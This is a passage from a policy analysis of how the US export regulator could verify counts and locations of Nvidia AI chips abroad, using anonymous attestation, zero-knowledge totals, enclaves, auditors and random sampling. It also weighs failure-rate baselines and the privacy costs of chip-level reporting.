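| BIS | Number of chips and total TPP under the license, by country | Which chips replied, how they are split among sites, whether they are the same chips as last quarter |
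| Operator | Which of its chips passed | Anything about other operators' chips |
| Nvidia | The sale list, which it already holds | Which of the listed chips replied |
| Aggregator and landmark servers | Codes, models, licenses and network addresses | Serial numbers and sale records |

The entry for Nvidia depends on how Nvidia makes the chips. If it kept copies of the chips' secrets, it could calculate every code for every quarter. Camenisch and colleagues deal with a similar problem by splitting the secret between the security chip and the computer it sits in, so that a dishonest chip maker has only half. They also require the computer to contribute some of the randomness in each reply. Otherwise, a rigged chip could hide its serial number in digits that look random.

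Network addresses are harder to hide. If Nvidia ran the landmark servers, as it does for its own location checks, it could see which data center each code came from. It still wouldn't know which chip had sent the code, but it would know how many chips were in the data center.

Anonymity also depends on the size of the group. The draft internet standard *Direct Anonymous Attestation for the Remote Attestation Procedures Architecture* (Birkholz, Newton and colleagues, 2025) requires a group large enough to hide each device but does not give a number. It also forbids any evidence that would single out a device. A full list of firmware settings might do that, so a chip should report only that its firmware is on the approved list. Hiding one chip among 10,000 identical H100s is easy enough. If Malaysia had only one server with a newer model of chip, a total for that model would identify the server.

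### A method from 2004

Ernie Brickell, Jan Camenisch and Liqun Chen published direct anonymous attestation (DAA) in 2004. They designed it for the trusted platform module (TPM), a security chip that can prove a personal computer is genuine. If a TPM used the same key for every website, the websites could track its owner. With DAA, an issuer enrolls each device once, and the device can then sign anonymously as a member of the group. The industry body behind the TPM included DAA in its TPM 1.2 specification.

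Brickell and Jiangtao Li later developed a version called EPID, which Intel adopted for its processors. EPID added a way to block a device using one of its past signatures, without knowing its key. This takes more computation as the list of blocked devices grows, because every signature must include a separate proof for each entry, so blocking 1,000 chips would add 1,000 proofs to each reply. For AI chips, it would probably be simpler to leave stolen and scrapped chips out of the next quarter's sale list, if Nvidia knows which ones they are.

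These schemes became part of TPM 2.0 and an international standard, ISO/IEC 20008-2, but Camenisch and colleagues describe flaws that other researchers had found in TPM 2.0. The published security proof was wrong, and the interface leaked information about the chip's secret, which could reduce the strength of a typical key from 128 bits to 85. An attacker who took over a computer could also recognize the anonymous signatures it had made earlier. The fixes required only small changes to the chip's commands. The design had these flaws despite years of expert review, so a new version for AI chips would deserve at least as much scrutiny.

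A draft by Birkholz and colleagues fits DAA into a general framework for attestation. A manufacturer can act as the issuer, as Nvidia would here. The issuer knows each device at enrollment but cannot recognize the device's later signatures, even if it works with whoever checks them. The draft lists an open-source library for TPM 2.0 as ready for production use. Birkholz and colleagues revised the draft in March 2026, but the standards body's tracker now shows it as expired. DAA has no built-in way to lift a device's anonymity later, so a regulator who wanted that option would have to add it.

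Many servers already contain a TPM, so an operator might be able to prove the number of its servers this way without any help from Nvidia. But the TPM usually sits on the motherboard, so an operator could sell the GPUs and still prove the same number of servers by keeping 1,250 motherboards running.

### Three simpler routes to the same total

An auditor could visit the operator's sites with the full list of chips, check it, and report only the total to BIS. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes the same basic check for a treaty, in which inspectors use each chip's identifier to confirm that the right chips are present and then count them. Avellar proposes auditors accredited by BIS, but no accreditation system exists yet. Auditors' reports under that proposal would also give BIS the serial numbers of the chips they checked, so BIS would have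 to accept a report that leaves them out.

The auditor could check a random sample instead of every chip. If 100 of the 10,000 were missing, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. Avellar suggests using serial numbers as a first screen and confirming with a signed reply from a powered-up chip. The auditor could also demand a particular chip at short notice. In Avellar's version of this check, BIS picks a serial number from a registry and the operator has 24 to 48 hours to ship the chip to a place such as a US embassy. If the auditor kept the registry instead, BIS would see only the few chips the auditor called in.

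The operator could use a secure enclave instead of an auditor. An enclave is a protected part of a processor that runs a program out of reach of the rest of the machine and signs a fingerprint of that program. The operator would feed it ordinary signed replies from all 10,000 chips, including their identities. The program would check the signatures, use the identities to discard repeats, and output only the total. Because the enclave would not reveal the identities, this method needs no codes or anonymous credentials and could work with the keys already in the chips.

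Imamura (2026), in *Attestable Audit*, explains that such a signed result works like a zero-knowledge proof backed by hardware. Imamura built a small version on an Intel processor, which ran a security checker on a program and certified the result without revealing the program's code. The method is meant for secret programs, but a counting program could be public, so BIS could itself build it from the source code and check the fingerprint.

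This method requires trust in Intel or whichever company makes the processor. Imamura leaves physical attacks out of the security analysis, which is a serious omission when the suspected violator owns the building, so BIS should probably require an auditor to host the machine. Imamura also points out that a developer could run many audits and show only the favorable ones. Under a cap on computing power, an operator could likewise count several different sets of chips and submit the lowest total. Repeating the count does little good for an operator that wants a high total, since leaving chips out only lowers the number.

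The operator's signed statement is cheapest of all, and regulators already depend on statements like it. Data centers with BIS's Data Center Validated End User status, which lets them receive controlled chips without individual licenses, must keep inventory logs and report twice a year, according to Avellar. Ansari finds that compute rules in the European Union and the United States, and the voluntary arrangements in the United Kingdom, have all rested on figures that companies report themselves, with no independent technical check. (President Trump revoked the US order in January 2025.)

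An auditor-hosted enclave looks like the best of the three options for the next few years. It hides as much from BIS as the zero-knowledge version would, and most of its parts already exist.

### What exists and what it might cost

| Part | For AI chips | In other fields |
|---|---|---|
| Signed replies that identify the chip | In use | In use |
| Timed location checks | Prototype on H100s | In use for locating internet addresses |
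| Anonymous credentials and codes | Only on paper | In millions of security chips |
| Published commitment to a sale list | Only on paper | Common in other software |
| Zero-knowledge proof of a total | Only on paper | Tested for billing |
| Enclave that counts chips | Only on paper | Prototype for software audits |
| Auditors accredited by BIS | Proposed | Routine in financial auditing |

Ordinary attestation, which identifies the chip, is fast enough. *EnclaveX* (2026) measured an average of 1.16 seconds for an Intel server with an H200, on a pre-production system that skipped one verification step. Servers can attest at the same time, so a fleet of 1,250 would not take much longer than a single server.

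The closest measurement of how long it takes to prove a total comes from billing. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (2026) tests proofs that an AI company charged a customer for the right number of tokens, the units of text that language models process. These proofs check hashed records and add up whole numbers, which is much of what the chip aggregator has to do. Making and checking 80 of them took about 12.4 seconds of processor time, or 0.155 seconds each. At that rate, 10,000 chips would take about 26 minutes on one processor, but the real figure would be higher because the aggregator must also check signatures.

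*Prezta* (2026) gives an idea of how much higher. It uses general-purpose software, which can prove the result of any ordinary program, to prove that a server applied its access rules correctly. Even an empty program took 3.8 seconds to prove, and checking signatures was one of the largest parts of the work of proving a real one. At 3.8 seconds per chip, the operator's 10,000 chips would take about 10.5 hours on one such machine, and the 275,000 accelerators in Epoch AI's estimate for Malaysia would take 12 days. Signature checks would add to this, though handling many chips in one proof would save a lot of time. Even if these estimates are too low by a factor of ten, a few machines could finish within the quarter.

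The engineering would probably cost more than the computing. Existing cost estimates for timed location checks don't include anonymous credentials or a complete sale list, and no one seems to have priced either.

Chips already in use might not need new firmware. The server, rather than the chip, could produce a zero-knowledge proof that a chip with a valid Nvidia certificate had signed the request, and make the code by hashing that chip's public key with the label. Each chip would still have one code per quarter, so the count would work. But Nvidia issued the certificates, so it could calculate every code from them, and so could BIS if it got the certificates from Nvidia. The server would also have to prove a signature check for every chip, and that kind of step slowed *Prezta* down.

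People who design verification systems mostly treat such proofs as future work. Ansari includes privacy-preserving verification among the mechanisms that do not yet exist "at governance grade", and O'Gara and colleagues present privacy-preserving reports as a goal with open research questions. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a design for parties that don't trust each other, evaluates evidence on isolated computers and keeps zero-knowledge proofs as a fallback in case they mature. These judgments cover problems much harder than counting chips, such as proving how a company trained a model, so they may be too pessimistic about proving a simple total.

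Zero-knowledge proofs remove the need to trust whoever does the arithmetic, but not the need to trust Nvidia, which could certify keys for chips that don't exist. The proofs also depend on the keys staying inside the chips, and Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access might extract them. They propose recognizing each GPU by its hardware fingerprint instead, and report up to 100% accuracy in small tests. Whoever measures a fingerprint can recognize the chip, though, so a count that relied on fingerprints would need an auditor or an enclave to keep the fingerprints from BIS.

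## Would an aggregate proof reveal that chips are missing?

An aggregate proof would reveal that chips are missing, but only if it counts the distinct chips from a particular sale, so that BIS can compare the count with the number sold. A proof of the responding chips' locations gives no information about the others. Even a good count can miss small losses, because they can look like ordinary breakdowns. It also can't cover chips that are in boxes, on a ship or offline unless someone has a duty to account for them.

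### 600 missing chips

Suppose the Malaysian operator has sold 600 of its 10,000 H100s to a smuggler, who has taken them to Shenzhen. At about $35,000 each, those 600 chips are worth $21 million. The other 9,400 remain in their racks. The operator can still prove some reassuring statements to BIS.

| Statement | Can the operator still prove it? |
|---|---|
| Every chip that replied is in Malaysia | Yes, because the 600 in Shenzhen stay silent |
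| BIS received 10,000 valid replies from H100s in Malaysia | Yes, if 600 chips reply twice |
| 10,000 different H100s replied from Malaysia | Yes, if the operator borrows or buys 600 from someone else |
| 10,000 different H100s from this sale replied from Malaysia | No, because only 9,400 of them are there |

The first statement would be true even if only one chip had replied. It is also the easiest to obtain, since any system of timed location checks produces it. Only the fourth would be false if chips were missing, because it requires the replies to come from different chips, all of them on the sale list for this license.

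BIS can already compare the total with the quantities in license applications and export filings. As Avellar notes, these records also list end users, but they cover everything ever shipped and don't show what is at a site now. If the operator had lawfully resold 150 chips since delivery, its total would be 150 short of the filings. Someone therefore has to update the sale list when chips change hands, or honest operators will fail the test.

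### Borrowed chips

An operator that is 600 chips short could forward 600 of the requests to a neighbor with 5,000 H100s of its own, without moving any servers. Both companies are in Malaysia, so the replies would arrive about as quickly as they should.

The chips' codes reveal the borrowing only if BIS chooses a label that is the same for every operator. If the label includes the operator's name, as in "Operator A, 2027-Q1", a borrowed chip produces one code for Operator A and an unrelated one for Operator B. Operator A can then report 10,000 chips and Operator B 5,000 without any code appearing twice, although they have only 14,400 chips between them. If every operator uses the label "2027-Q1", the 600 borrowed chips produce the same codes both times, so the aggregator receives 15,000 replies but only 14,400 different codes.

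The duplicates show that chips are missing but not which company lost them. The sale list can identify the company, because the 600 chips can prove only that they were sold under B's license. If the count requires that proof, borrowed chips fail even when the codes are specific to one operator. Regime-wide codes are still a useful second check, because the list may be out of date or may record only the country of sale.

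One label should also cover the whole period in which operators report. If the label changed every day, the same 600 chips could reply for A on 5 January and for B on 20 March without producing any repeated codes. The disadvantage of a single label is that the aggregator will also notice lawful resales, since a chip resold in February will show up under both owners.

Regime-wide codes can't expose a lender that doesn't have to report. They also can't detect an operator that buys 600 used H100s to fill the gap, because the previous owner will have stopped reporting them. The shortage moves to the previous owner's count, if that owner has one. At the operator, only the sale list would reveal the substitution.

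### How many silent chips are normal?

Some chips in a large data center are always broken. In their talk *Operating Tens of Thousands of GPUs on Hyperscalers*, Nvidia engineers Hoffman and Smith (2026) point out that with 10,000 GPUs, even a 0.01% failure rate means a failure every day. BIS needs to know whether 600 chips that don't respond would stand out from the broken ones.

No one seems to have measured failure rates in order to count chips, but engineers have published them for other reasons. In *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025) studied two and a half years of error logs from Delta, a university system with 1,168 Nvidia GPUs. They estimate that each server was available 99.5% of the time. Avellar cites a replacement rate of about 0.45% a year at the center that runs Delta. *The infrastructure powering IBM's Gen AI model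 development* (2024) reports that about 2% of the servers in IBM's Vela cluster crashed in an average month and 5% in the worst. Lockwood's online notes about reliability include Meta's figures for training a model on about 16,000 GPUs.

| Measurement | Scaled to 10,000 chips in 1,250 servers |
|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues: servers available 99.5% of the time | About 50 chips off at any moment |
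| Avellar: 0.45% of GPUs replaced a year | 45 chips a year, or about 11 a quarter |
| *The infrastructure powering IBM's Gen AI model development*: 2% of servers crash in a month, 5% at worst | Crashes affect 200 chips in a month, 500 at worst |
| Lockwood: 220 interruptions from faulty GPUs or their memory in 54 days | About 230 interruptions a quarter |

If BIS counted every chip at noon on one day, it could expect to find about 50 silent on Delta's figures. Vela's figures suggest the number could be higher. When a board that holds eight GPUs fails there, the server leaves the cluster, and the vendor usually has to repair or replace it. If every crashed server stayed away for a month, 500 chips could be silent after the worst month, and a loss of 600 would hardly look unusual. That assumption overstates the number, since Vela's staff can fix some crashes by replacing a memory module. A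 system-wide outage on the day of the count would also silence a whole site. Delta had eight such outages in the study period, one of them after a tornado disturbed its power supply.

Most faults are short. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) describes a year of running 128 second-hand GPUs, in which only 13.8% of the incidents that affected service required a new part. Resets fixed the rest. Repairs that need parts or a vendor take longer:

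- *SIGMA* (2025) reports that automation cut the average time to return a server to service from 55.5 hours to about 5, but this assumes that replacements are at hand. The real limit was the vendor's repair schedule.
- *From ASIC to Fleet* (2026) gives repair times for a large cloud operator's own network card, whose failure could cut off a server full of healthy GPUs. One repair in ten took longer than 188 hours, or almost eight days.
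- On Delta, one memory fault lasted 17 days because nobody was monitoring for it.

All of these would be over within a month, so BIS should count a chip as present if it replies at least once during the month. A threshold of 1%, or 100 chips, looks reasonable for chips that never reply. After a month as bad as Vela's worst, crashes alone would reach that threshold only if one in five of the crashed servers stayed down for the whole of the following month. The missing 600 chips would be six times the threshold.

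A missing chip becomes overdue later when the counting window is longer. If a chip replies on 1 January and leaves the next day, it becomes overdue at the end of February with monthly counts and on 30 June with quarterly counts.

Spare servers could make this threshold unreliable. Vela keeps about 10% of its servers in reserve to replace failed ones. The same share for the Malaysian operator would be 1,000 chips. If the operator left its spares switched off, its count could be 1,000 chips short every month even though none were missing. BIS would need to require the operator to start each spare at least once in every reporting period.

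### The same 600 or a different 600?

Suppose 9,400 chips reply in every quarter of 2027, and the operator explains that it overhauls its servers in rotation, with a different 600 chips out of service each quarter. But the same 600 chips may have been in Shenzhen all year. If the codes change each quarter, the totals are the same in both cases.

If each chip kept the same code for a year, the aggregator could tell whether the same chips were missing every quarter by counting the chips that replied at least once. If a random 6% failed to reply each quarter, the chance that a particular chip missed all four counts would be 0.06^4, or about 0.001%, so the yearly total would be 10,000 or very close to it. If the same 600 were gone all year, the total would be 9,400. BIS would still receive only a number, but the aggregator could follow each code for a year instead of a quarter.

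There may be a way to keep the quarterly codes. A chip that replies in the second quarter can use its secret to recalculate its first-quarter code inside a zero-knowledge proof, and prove that the code is absent from the first quarter's records without revealing it. If outages rotate at random, about 36 of the 600 chips missing in the first quarter would also miss the second, and the other 564 could give this proof. If the same 600 are missing both times, none could. Nobody appears to have built such a check for AI chips, and it still depends on each chip keeping one secret from quarter to quarter. An ordinary list of serial numbers gives the same answer without cryptography, but it names every chip.

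Small, steady losses are harder to detect. An honest operator with 10,000 chips might replace about 45 a year, and 60 in a bad year would not be surprising. An operator of the same size that sold 20 chips a year, worth $700,000 in total, and reported them as dead would probably escape notice. BIS could compare the number of reported failures with the number of dead chips returned to the vendor, which needs only totals, but that would not work for chips the operator claimed to have scrapped itself.

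### Asking for 60 chips at random

A regulator could also sample chips at random, as an auditor might, and ask the operator to produce each one, either in person or through a signed, timed reply. If a share f of the chips is gone and the regulator asks for n of them, the chance that at least one is missing is:

1 − (1 − f)^n

If 5% of the chips are missing, the chance that 60 random draws include at least one missing chip is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%. If 600 of 10,000 are missing, the chance is about 98%. Smaller losses require many more draws. If only 20 of the 10,000 are missing, the regulator needs about 1,400 draws for a 95% chance of finding one.

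The number of draws needed depends much more on the share of chips missing than on the size of the fleet. If 5% of the roughly 275,000 accelerators in Epoch AI's estimate for Malaysia were missing, 60 draws would again be enough. But 600 missing chips would be about 0.2% of that national pool, and finding one would take about 1,370 draws. Sampling therefore works best one operator at a time.

The regulator has to choose which chips to check. If the operator chooses, it will offer 60 of the 9,400 it still has and pass every time. Anonymous replies don't help, because the regulator can't tell whether they came from the chips it drew. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) proposes that inspectors looking for tampered chips pick a random sample by unique identifier, at short notice. ChinaTalk's *how to enforce the chip ban* proposes a similar check for smuggling,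 in which sellers would register each controlled chip with BIS under an ID assigned in manufacturing, and BIS would randomly check that the registered owner still had it.

The regulator could identify a chip without its serial number. It could ask for entry 4,817 on a sale list that Nvidia had committed to but not disclosed, and the chip could prove that it was that entry. The regulator would learn nothing else about the chip, though it could link repeated checks of the same chip if it reused the entry number. If the regulator checked 60 of 10,000 chips this way, the other 9,940 would stay anonymous.

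A chip that doesn't respond may be switched off rather than smuggled. On Delta's figures, about one honest operator in four would have at least one of its 60 sampled chips switched off when the request arrived. The regulator could demand a larger sample and ignore the first few absences. With 120 draws and an alarm only at four or more absences, it would catch a 600-chip loss about 93% of the time and raise a false alarm against fewer than 1% of honest operators. A simpler option is to give the operator a few days to produce the missing chip, working or not, which is possible only because the regulator knows which chip it asked for.

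Avellar's limit of 24 to 48 hours for handing over a chip is meant to help confirm that it was already in the country, but a smuggler on good terms with his buyer could probably fly missing chips back in time. A flight from Shenzhen to Kuala Lumpur takes about four hours, and a draw of 60 chips would typically include only three or four of the missing 600. Avellar's suggestion that BIS require established couriers would make returning them harder. A timed reply within the hour would be harder still to fake, but chips that are switched off could not send one.

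The regulator can spread its random checks over time. Checking ten chips a month for six months has the same 95% chance of revealing that 5% of the chips are missing as checking 60 at once, as long as the missing chips stay missing. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) finds a similar effect for illegal training runs. A developer who stretches a run over a longer period can use fewer chips, but inspectors sample each chip more times, so the developer's chance of escaping detection rises by less than 5%.

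Inspectors can combine a count with a random sample, and the cost looks modest. In *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, Grunewald describes an auditor who checks that a site has the expected number of servers, then closely examines a few chosen at random. He and his co-authors estimate that 70 inspections a month per million chips, with more frequent visits to larger sites, would give a 95% chance of detecting a random chip's diversion within six months. This would cost about $2.5 million a year. At that rate of inspection, Malaysia's 275,000 chips would need about 230 inspections a year. BIS makes about 1,500 end-use checks a year for all controlled goods worldwide, which is why Grunewald would give the job to private auditors.

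### Chips that do not reply

An aggregate count doesn't distinguish between a chip in a warehouse, a chip on a ship and a chip in Shenzhen. Per-chip evidence shows which chips haven't reported, but not why.

Chips in storage are the easiest to check. AI chips need racks, cooling and network equipment to run, so an operator can easily show that chips are idle, for instance by stacking them on a table, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out. But dummies look much like idle chips, as the Super Micro auditors allegedly found, so an inspector should also pick a few chips and power them up.

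Some sites keep their computers off the internet for security, so a landmark server can't reach them. An auditor could carry a trusted computer into the building, collect the signed replies and leave with only a total. The location evidence would be better than usual because the auditor's computer could time the replies from a few meters away, but every count would require a visit. A smuggler could also claim that his chips were on an isolated network, so BIS should require operators to declare such sites in advance.

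Silence has to be a breach before it can be useful evidence. *Location Verification for AI Chips* lists chips that never report, or that report and then stop, as signs of suspicious behavior, but an owner with no duty to report has done nothing wrong by staying silent. A later plan with the same title, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, would require owners to report events such as resale and decommissioning that take chips offline. ChinaTalk's proposal adds chips that are lost or destroyed. With rules like these, an operator's figures have to add up:

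chips sold = replied + under repair + in storage or transit + resold or scrapped + unexplained

Suppose 9,400 of 10,000 chips reply and the operator declares 20 under repair. That leaves 580 unexplained, and BIS can demand an explanation without knowing which chips they are. A dishonest operator might then falsely report the 580 as scrapped or stored. Scrapping that many would amount to about 13 years of replacements at Delta's rate, and if the operator says they are in storage, an inspector can ask for the address.

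Scrapping is one case where somebody has to know which chip is which. Maarten Bron of Keysight, a test equipment company, told Semiconductor Engineering that anyone who extracted the security data from a decommissioned chip could in theory use it to give a processor a false history. An operator could scrap 600 old chips, keep their keys and use the keys to reply on behalf of 600 chips it had sold to a smuggler. Nvidia could remove the scrapped chips from the sale list only if the operator identified them.

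New chips need a deadline for their first reply and someone responsible for meeting it. A buyer that exists only on paper, as may have been true in the Lui case, would not answer BIS, so the seller should probably be responsible until the buyer's chips have replied at least once.

### Finding the missing chips

The total of 9,400 shows that 600 chips are missing and that this operator had them last, which may be enough to hold somebody responsible. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a chain of custody that records who is responsible for each advanced chip and makes the latest holder responsible if a chip is diverted. If one operator is the latest holder of all 10,000, this rule works without identifying individual chips. It fails if BIS receives only a national total, because the 600 could then be missing from any operator in Malaysia.

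Totals for smaller groups would narrow the search. If the 10,000 chips arrived in 20 deliveries of 500, the operator could prove a total for each delivery. BIS might find that all 600 missing chips came from two deliveries, and investigators could start with those invoices and warehouses. Smaller groups reveal more about the operator, and proving a total for a group of one chip amounts to reporting its serial number.

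Frequent totals can also show when a sudden loss happened. If 9,990 chips reply on 10 March and 9,390 on 12 March, investigators know which nights' gate records and freight bookings to check, without identifying any chip. But if the operator removes seven chips a day for three months, the daily totals show little more than a slow decline. To find out when each chip was removed, investigators would need to know when it last replied.

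Investigators can't trace missing chips from totals alone. They have to find each chip and identify it by its device key. If the chip had been replying with quarterly codes, it could also recalculate its old codes, provided that its designers allowed it to answer for past periods. Investigators could then match these codes to the aggregator's records to find the last quarter in which the chip replied, and under whose license.

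## What does reporting chip identity expose, and to whom?

A single report that a named chip replied from Malaysia on 5 January reveals almost nothing. A year of such reports, combined with the sale list, would show when an operator switches on new machines, which sites it is emptying, who buys its old chips and how often its servers break. Reporting only a total would hide most of that, but it would do much less to address fears of kill switches, hidden access and American control, which trade groups and the Chinese government raise most often.

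### What a year of reports would show

Suppose BIS had the Malaysian operator's 10,000 H100s report their identities and sites every week. The table compares what BIS would learn from those reports with what it would learn from a weekly total.

| Event | Weekly total | Identified reports |
|---|---|---|
| The operator switches on 2,000 new chips | Rises by 2,000 | Which delivery they came from, and how long they sat in storage |
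| It moves 2,000 chips from Johor to Selangor | Dips, then recovers | Both sites, the dates, and how long the chips were off |
| It resells 800 chips | Falls by 800 | The buyer, once the chips reply from the buyer's site |
| Servers in one building keep failing | Dips slightly | Which building, which delivery, and how long each repair takes |
| One customer rents the same 64 servers all year | No change | Nothing, unless someone adds other records |

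Totals can also hint at a resale. If the operator's total falls by 800 in the week that a competitor's rises by 800, anyone who sees both can guess that the operator sold chips to the competitor, but identified reports would confirm it.

BIS could also infer things that no one had reported. Chips that always go offline and come back in groups of eight probably share a server, and servers that go offline together probably share a power supply or a network switch. A competitor with this data could tell the operator's customers how often the operator's machines fail. A lender might care more that the 2,000 chips sat in boxes for five months.

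In the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, supporters of location checks reply that timing places a chip only to within about 50 miles. This imprecision protects an operator less than it seems to if the report also identifies the chip. The chip can be traced to a license that names the buyer, and few buildings within 50 miles of Johor Bahru, for example, could hold a thousand H100 servers. Singapore is also within 50 miles of Johor Bahru, so a check too imprecise to prove which country a chip is in might still reveal which building it is in.

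### Matching customers to machines

A chip's identity doesn't reveal who is using the chip. Someone would have to join the reports to another record, such as:

- the operator's billing records, which show which customer rented which server;
- a customer's own notes, since anyone who rents a whole server can usually read its chips' serial numbers;
- Nvidia's attestation logs, because a customer who has a rented chip checked before sending it confidential data shows Nvidia the chip's certificate, perhaps from the customer's own network address.

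With any of these, the reports would show where a customer's work runs and when the operator moves it. Nobody seems to have measured how often such matching would succeed, and there are no known cases of it.

Usage data would expose more than chip identity does. Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide* describes a page for each machine with its host name, software versions and graphs of utilization, temperature and power. Nvidia's (2026) notes to the monitoring agent's code also list network use and containers, the packages in which operators run software. Container names can reveal a project or a customer, though it is unclear whether the agent sends them.

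Suppose 4,096 chips go to full power together on 3 March and stop together on 20 April. That looks like a 48-day training run, or about 4.7 million chip-hours, which would cost about $9.4 million at $2 per chip-hour. A competitor that knows one AI company rents most of the site then has a good estimate of that company's training budget and a hint about when the company's next model will be ready.

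The Center for AI Safety Action Fund concedes that power patterns could reveal training schedules, but argues that if companies accept that kind of monitoring for commercial reasons, reporting a rough location adds little. This was a fair reply to critics while the monitoring was optional. But Nvidia now requires cloud companies outside the United States to use a tool that was built to collect usage data as well as identity, and press reports of the requirement mention no version that sends only identity and location. For those companies, reporting chip identity may also mean handing over the more invasive usage data.

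### What Nvidia could do with the data

Nvidia knows where many of its chips went first and, for fleets that use its service, how the chips are running. It could use this information to find bad parts sooner. Nvidia says it will keep gathering anonymous fault signals across all installations to build models that predict failures. Operators have a reason to want earlier warning of failures, and the cloud companies Lambda and IREN gave feedback on an early version.

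The same data could help Nvidia sell chips. A customer whose machines are 95% busy will soon need more of them and may not negotiate hard on price. A customer at 40% might be about to sell some used chips, which would compete with new ones. Nvidia also runs a cloud service, DGX Cloud, so some of the companies that report to it are also its competitors. There is no public evidence that Nvidia has used the data in these ways. Operators can read the agent's code to see what leaves their servers, but they can't see what Nvidia does with the data.

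A proven total sent to BIS would leave all of this as it is, since Nvidia would still be collecting its own data.

### What the US government could do with it

BIS wants the data to find diverted chips. US trade negotiators and intelligence agencies might also want it, because it would show which foreign companies and ministries have working AI chips, and how many. CSIS notes that the original Chip Security Act would have let the Commerce Department monitor how buyers use chips after export and collect data from exporters.

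Supporters answer that companies would hold the data. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says agencies would get no live feed, and companies would notify them only of credible evidence of diversion or tampering. Dorsey (2026), writing for the conservative Heritage Foundation, similarly argues in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* that companies would not have to hand over proprietary information or customers' data.

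These replies leave out that the bill lets Commerce keep its own record of each exported product's location and user. Even if Commerce never keeps one, BIS can demand a US company's records, including data that Nvidia holds. An operator that objects to the US government having its chip list should probably object to Nvidia having it too.

Kill switches are a separate worry. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, which opposes the act, points out that the Senate bill told two departments to study ways to "modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips. It fears that this would lead to a kill switch, which could put lives at risk if the chips were used for health care or infrastructure. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that the act "explicitly forbids" such mechanisms, but the clause it quotes only bars reading the act as requiring them. Commerce could still require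 stronger mechanisms after its study, and whether those could include a kill switch would depend on how the courts read that clause.

The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade group, objects to what the Chip Security Act might later require. In DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, ITI's Mike Flynn writes that a newer draft mentions "workload verification methods", meaning checks on what a chip is computing, and argues that foreign customers would dislike even the suggestion of them. Supporters correctly reply that a timed location check can't reveal models or data, but this doesn't address a requirement that Commerce might add later.

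Neither objection depends much on whether chips report their identity. A regulator could require a kill switch in chips that report anonymously, and might want workload checks whether or not it knew which chips it was checking.

### Countries where the chips run

Malaysia already requires permits for moving US AI chips, and it could ask operators for the same reports that BIS receives. It could use them to catch chips leaving without a permit, which would help BIS too. It could also learn which foreign companies own the most valuable machines in the country, which those companies might not want a government to know during a dispute.

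Reports that identify each chip also reveal information about the host country itself. If a Malaysian ministry bought 500 chips for its own data center, the reports would show Washington whether the chips were running and when the ministry moved them. A national total would hide the ministry's chips among the others in the country.

China has objected more strongly than any other country. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had weakened to meet US export limits, and to hand over documents. Export Compliance Daily's *China Asks Nvidia to Explain Possible Security Risks of Exported H20 Chips* (2025) quotes the regulator's notice, which cited US lawmakers' calls for tracking features and claimed that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technologies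 were "mature". An Nvidia spokesperson told the AP, in a story carried by Fortune (2025), that the company's chips have no backdoors that would let anyone control or access them remotely.

In its published case, the regulator relied on what Americans had proposed or said and reported no test of an H20. China is also the main target of the export controls, so it has a strong reason to discourage tools that enforce them. Still, the episode shows that a proposal can damage trust before anyone builds anything. Nvidia announced its monitoring service only that December, and stressed that it was optional.

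Reporting only an anonymous total would probably not have satisfied the Chinese regulator, because a government that suspects a chip has hidden functions has no reason to believe the chip's identity is kept private as promised. Publishing the software for inspection would help a little, but it wouldn't settle doubts about the hardware.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes Nvidia's argument that "software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors". That defense has become harder to make, because a cloud company in Jakarta that must run the software to do business with Nvidia has less control over it than a user who can choose whether to run it.

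### A thief with the database

A central list of chips, with their sites and owners, would attract several kinds of thieves. Ordinary criminals could use it to find sites with a few hundred chips and probably little security. Two hundred chips at about $35,000 each are worth about $7 million. A foreign intelligence service would be more interested in the largest sites.

Smugglers could use a stolen sale list to deceive inspectors. In the Super Micro case, someone allegedly moved real stickers onto dummy servers. With the list, a smuggler could instead print stickers with the numbers an inspector expected. The list would not help smugglers defeat checks that use device keys, because it would contain only the public keys.

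The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law worries that attackers could exploit the checking software itself. Nvidia sells the same chips at home and abroad, so a flaw could expose the location of chips "used in our most sensitive government, military, business, and critical infrastructure systems". Supporters reply, fairly convincingly, that timed checks need only a software update, which a US military site could leave out. But this reply doesn't address the database, which would exist however well the chips were protected.

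In *Chips Security Act gains industry support*, a short and scornful blog post, Muffett expects attacks like those of Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group that broke into US telephone companies and reportedly reached the systems they used for court-ordered wiretaps. The comparison is apt in one respect, because a foreign state obtained information from a system built to give it to the authorities.

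How much a breach would matter depends on what the database holds. A serial number stays the same for the life of the chip, so a thief could match a list stolen in 2027 with another stolen in 2030. Scoped pseudonyms, which change each reporting period, would prevent matching across periods. If BIS collected only totals, it would have no list of chips to lose, though Nvidia's sales list would still be worth stealing.

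### Intel's serial number, 1999

In January 1999, Intel announced that its new Pentium III processor would carry a 96-bit serial number that software could read. Intel thought online shops could use it to recognize customers' computers and companies could use it to track their own. Two privacy groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and Junkbusters, called for a boycott because websites could have used the number to track people across the internet. Intel quickly agreed to supply software that turned the number off by default. Then the German magazine *c't* reported that a program could turn it back on without the user's knowledge. In 2000, Intel said it would leave the number out of its next processor.

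The main privacy argument against the Pentium III's serial number in 1999 applies poorly to data centers. A home computer usually belonged to one person or family, so its number was close to a personal identifier. An H100 in Johor belongs to a company and might run jobs for a bank and a game studio on the same day. Any program could also read the Pentium III's number, whereas chip reports would go to a short list of recipients.

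It applies better to small operators. If a university laboratory owns a single eight-chip server, a record of when that server is on effectively shows when the laboratory's researchers work.

The dispute also shows that a software switch does little to reassure people who distrust the company that wrote it. Intel could drop the serial number without losing processor sales, but Nvidia can't drop the check if a law or a license requires it.

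### Has tracking cost anyone a sale?

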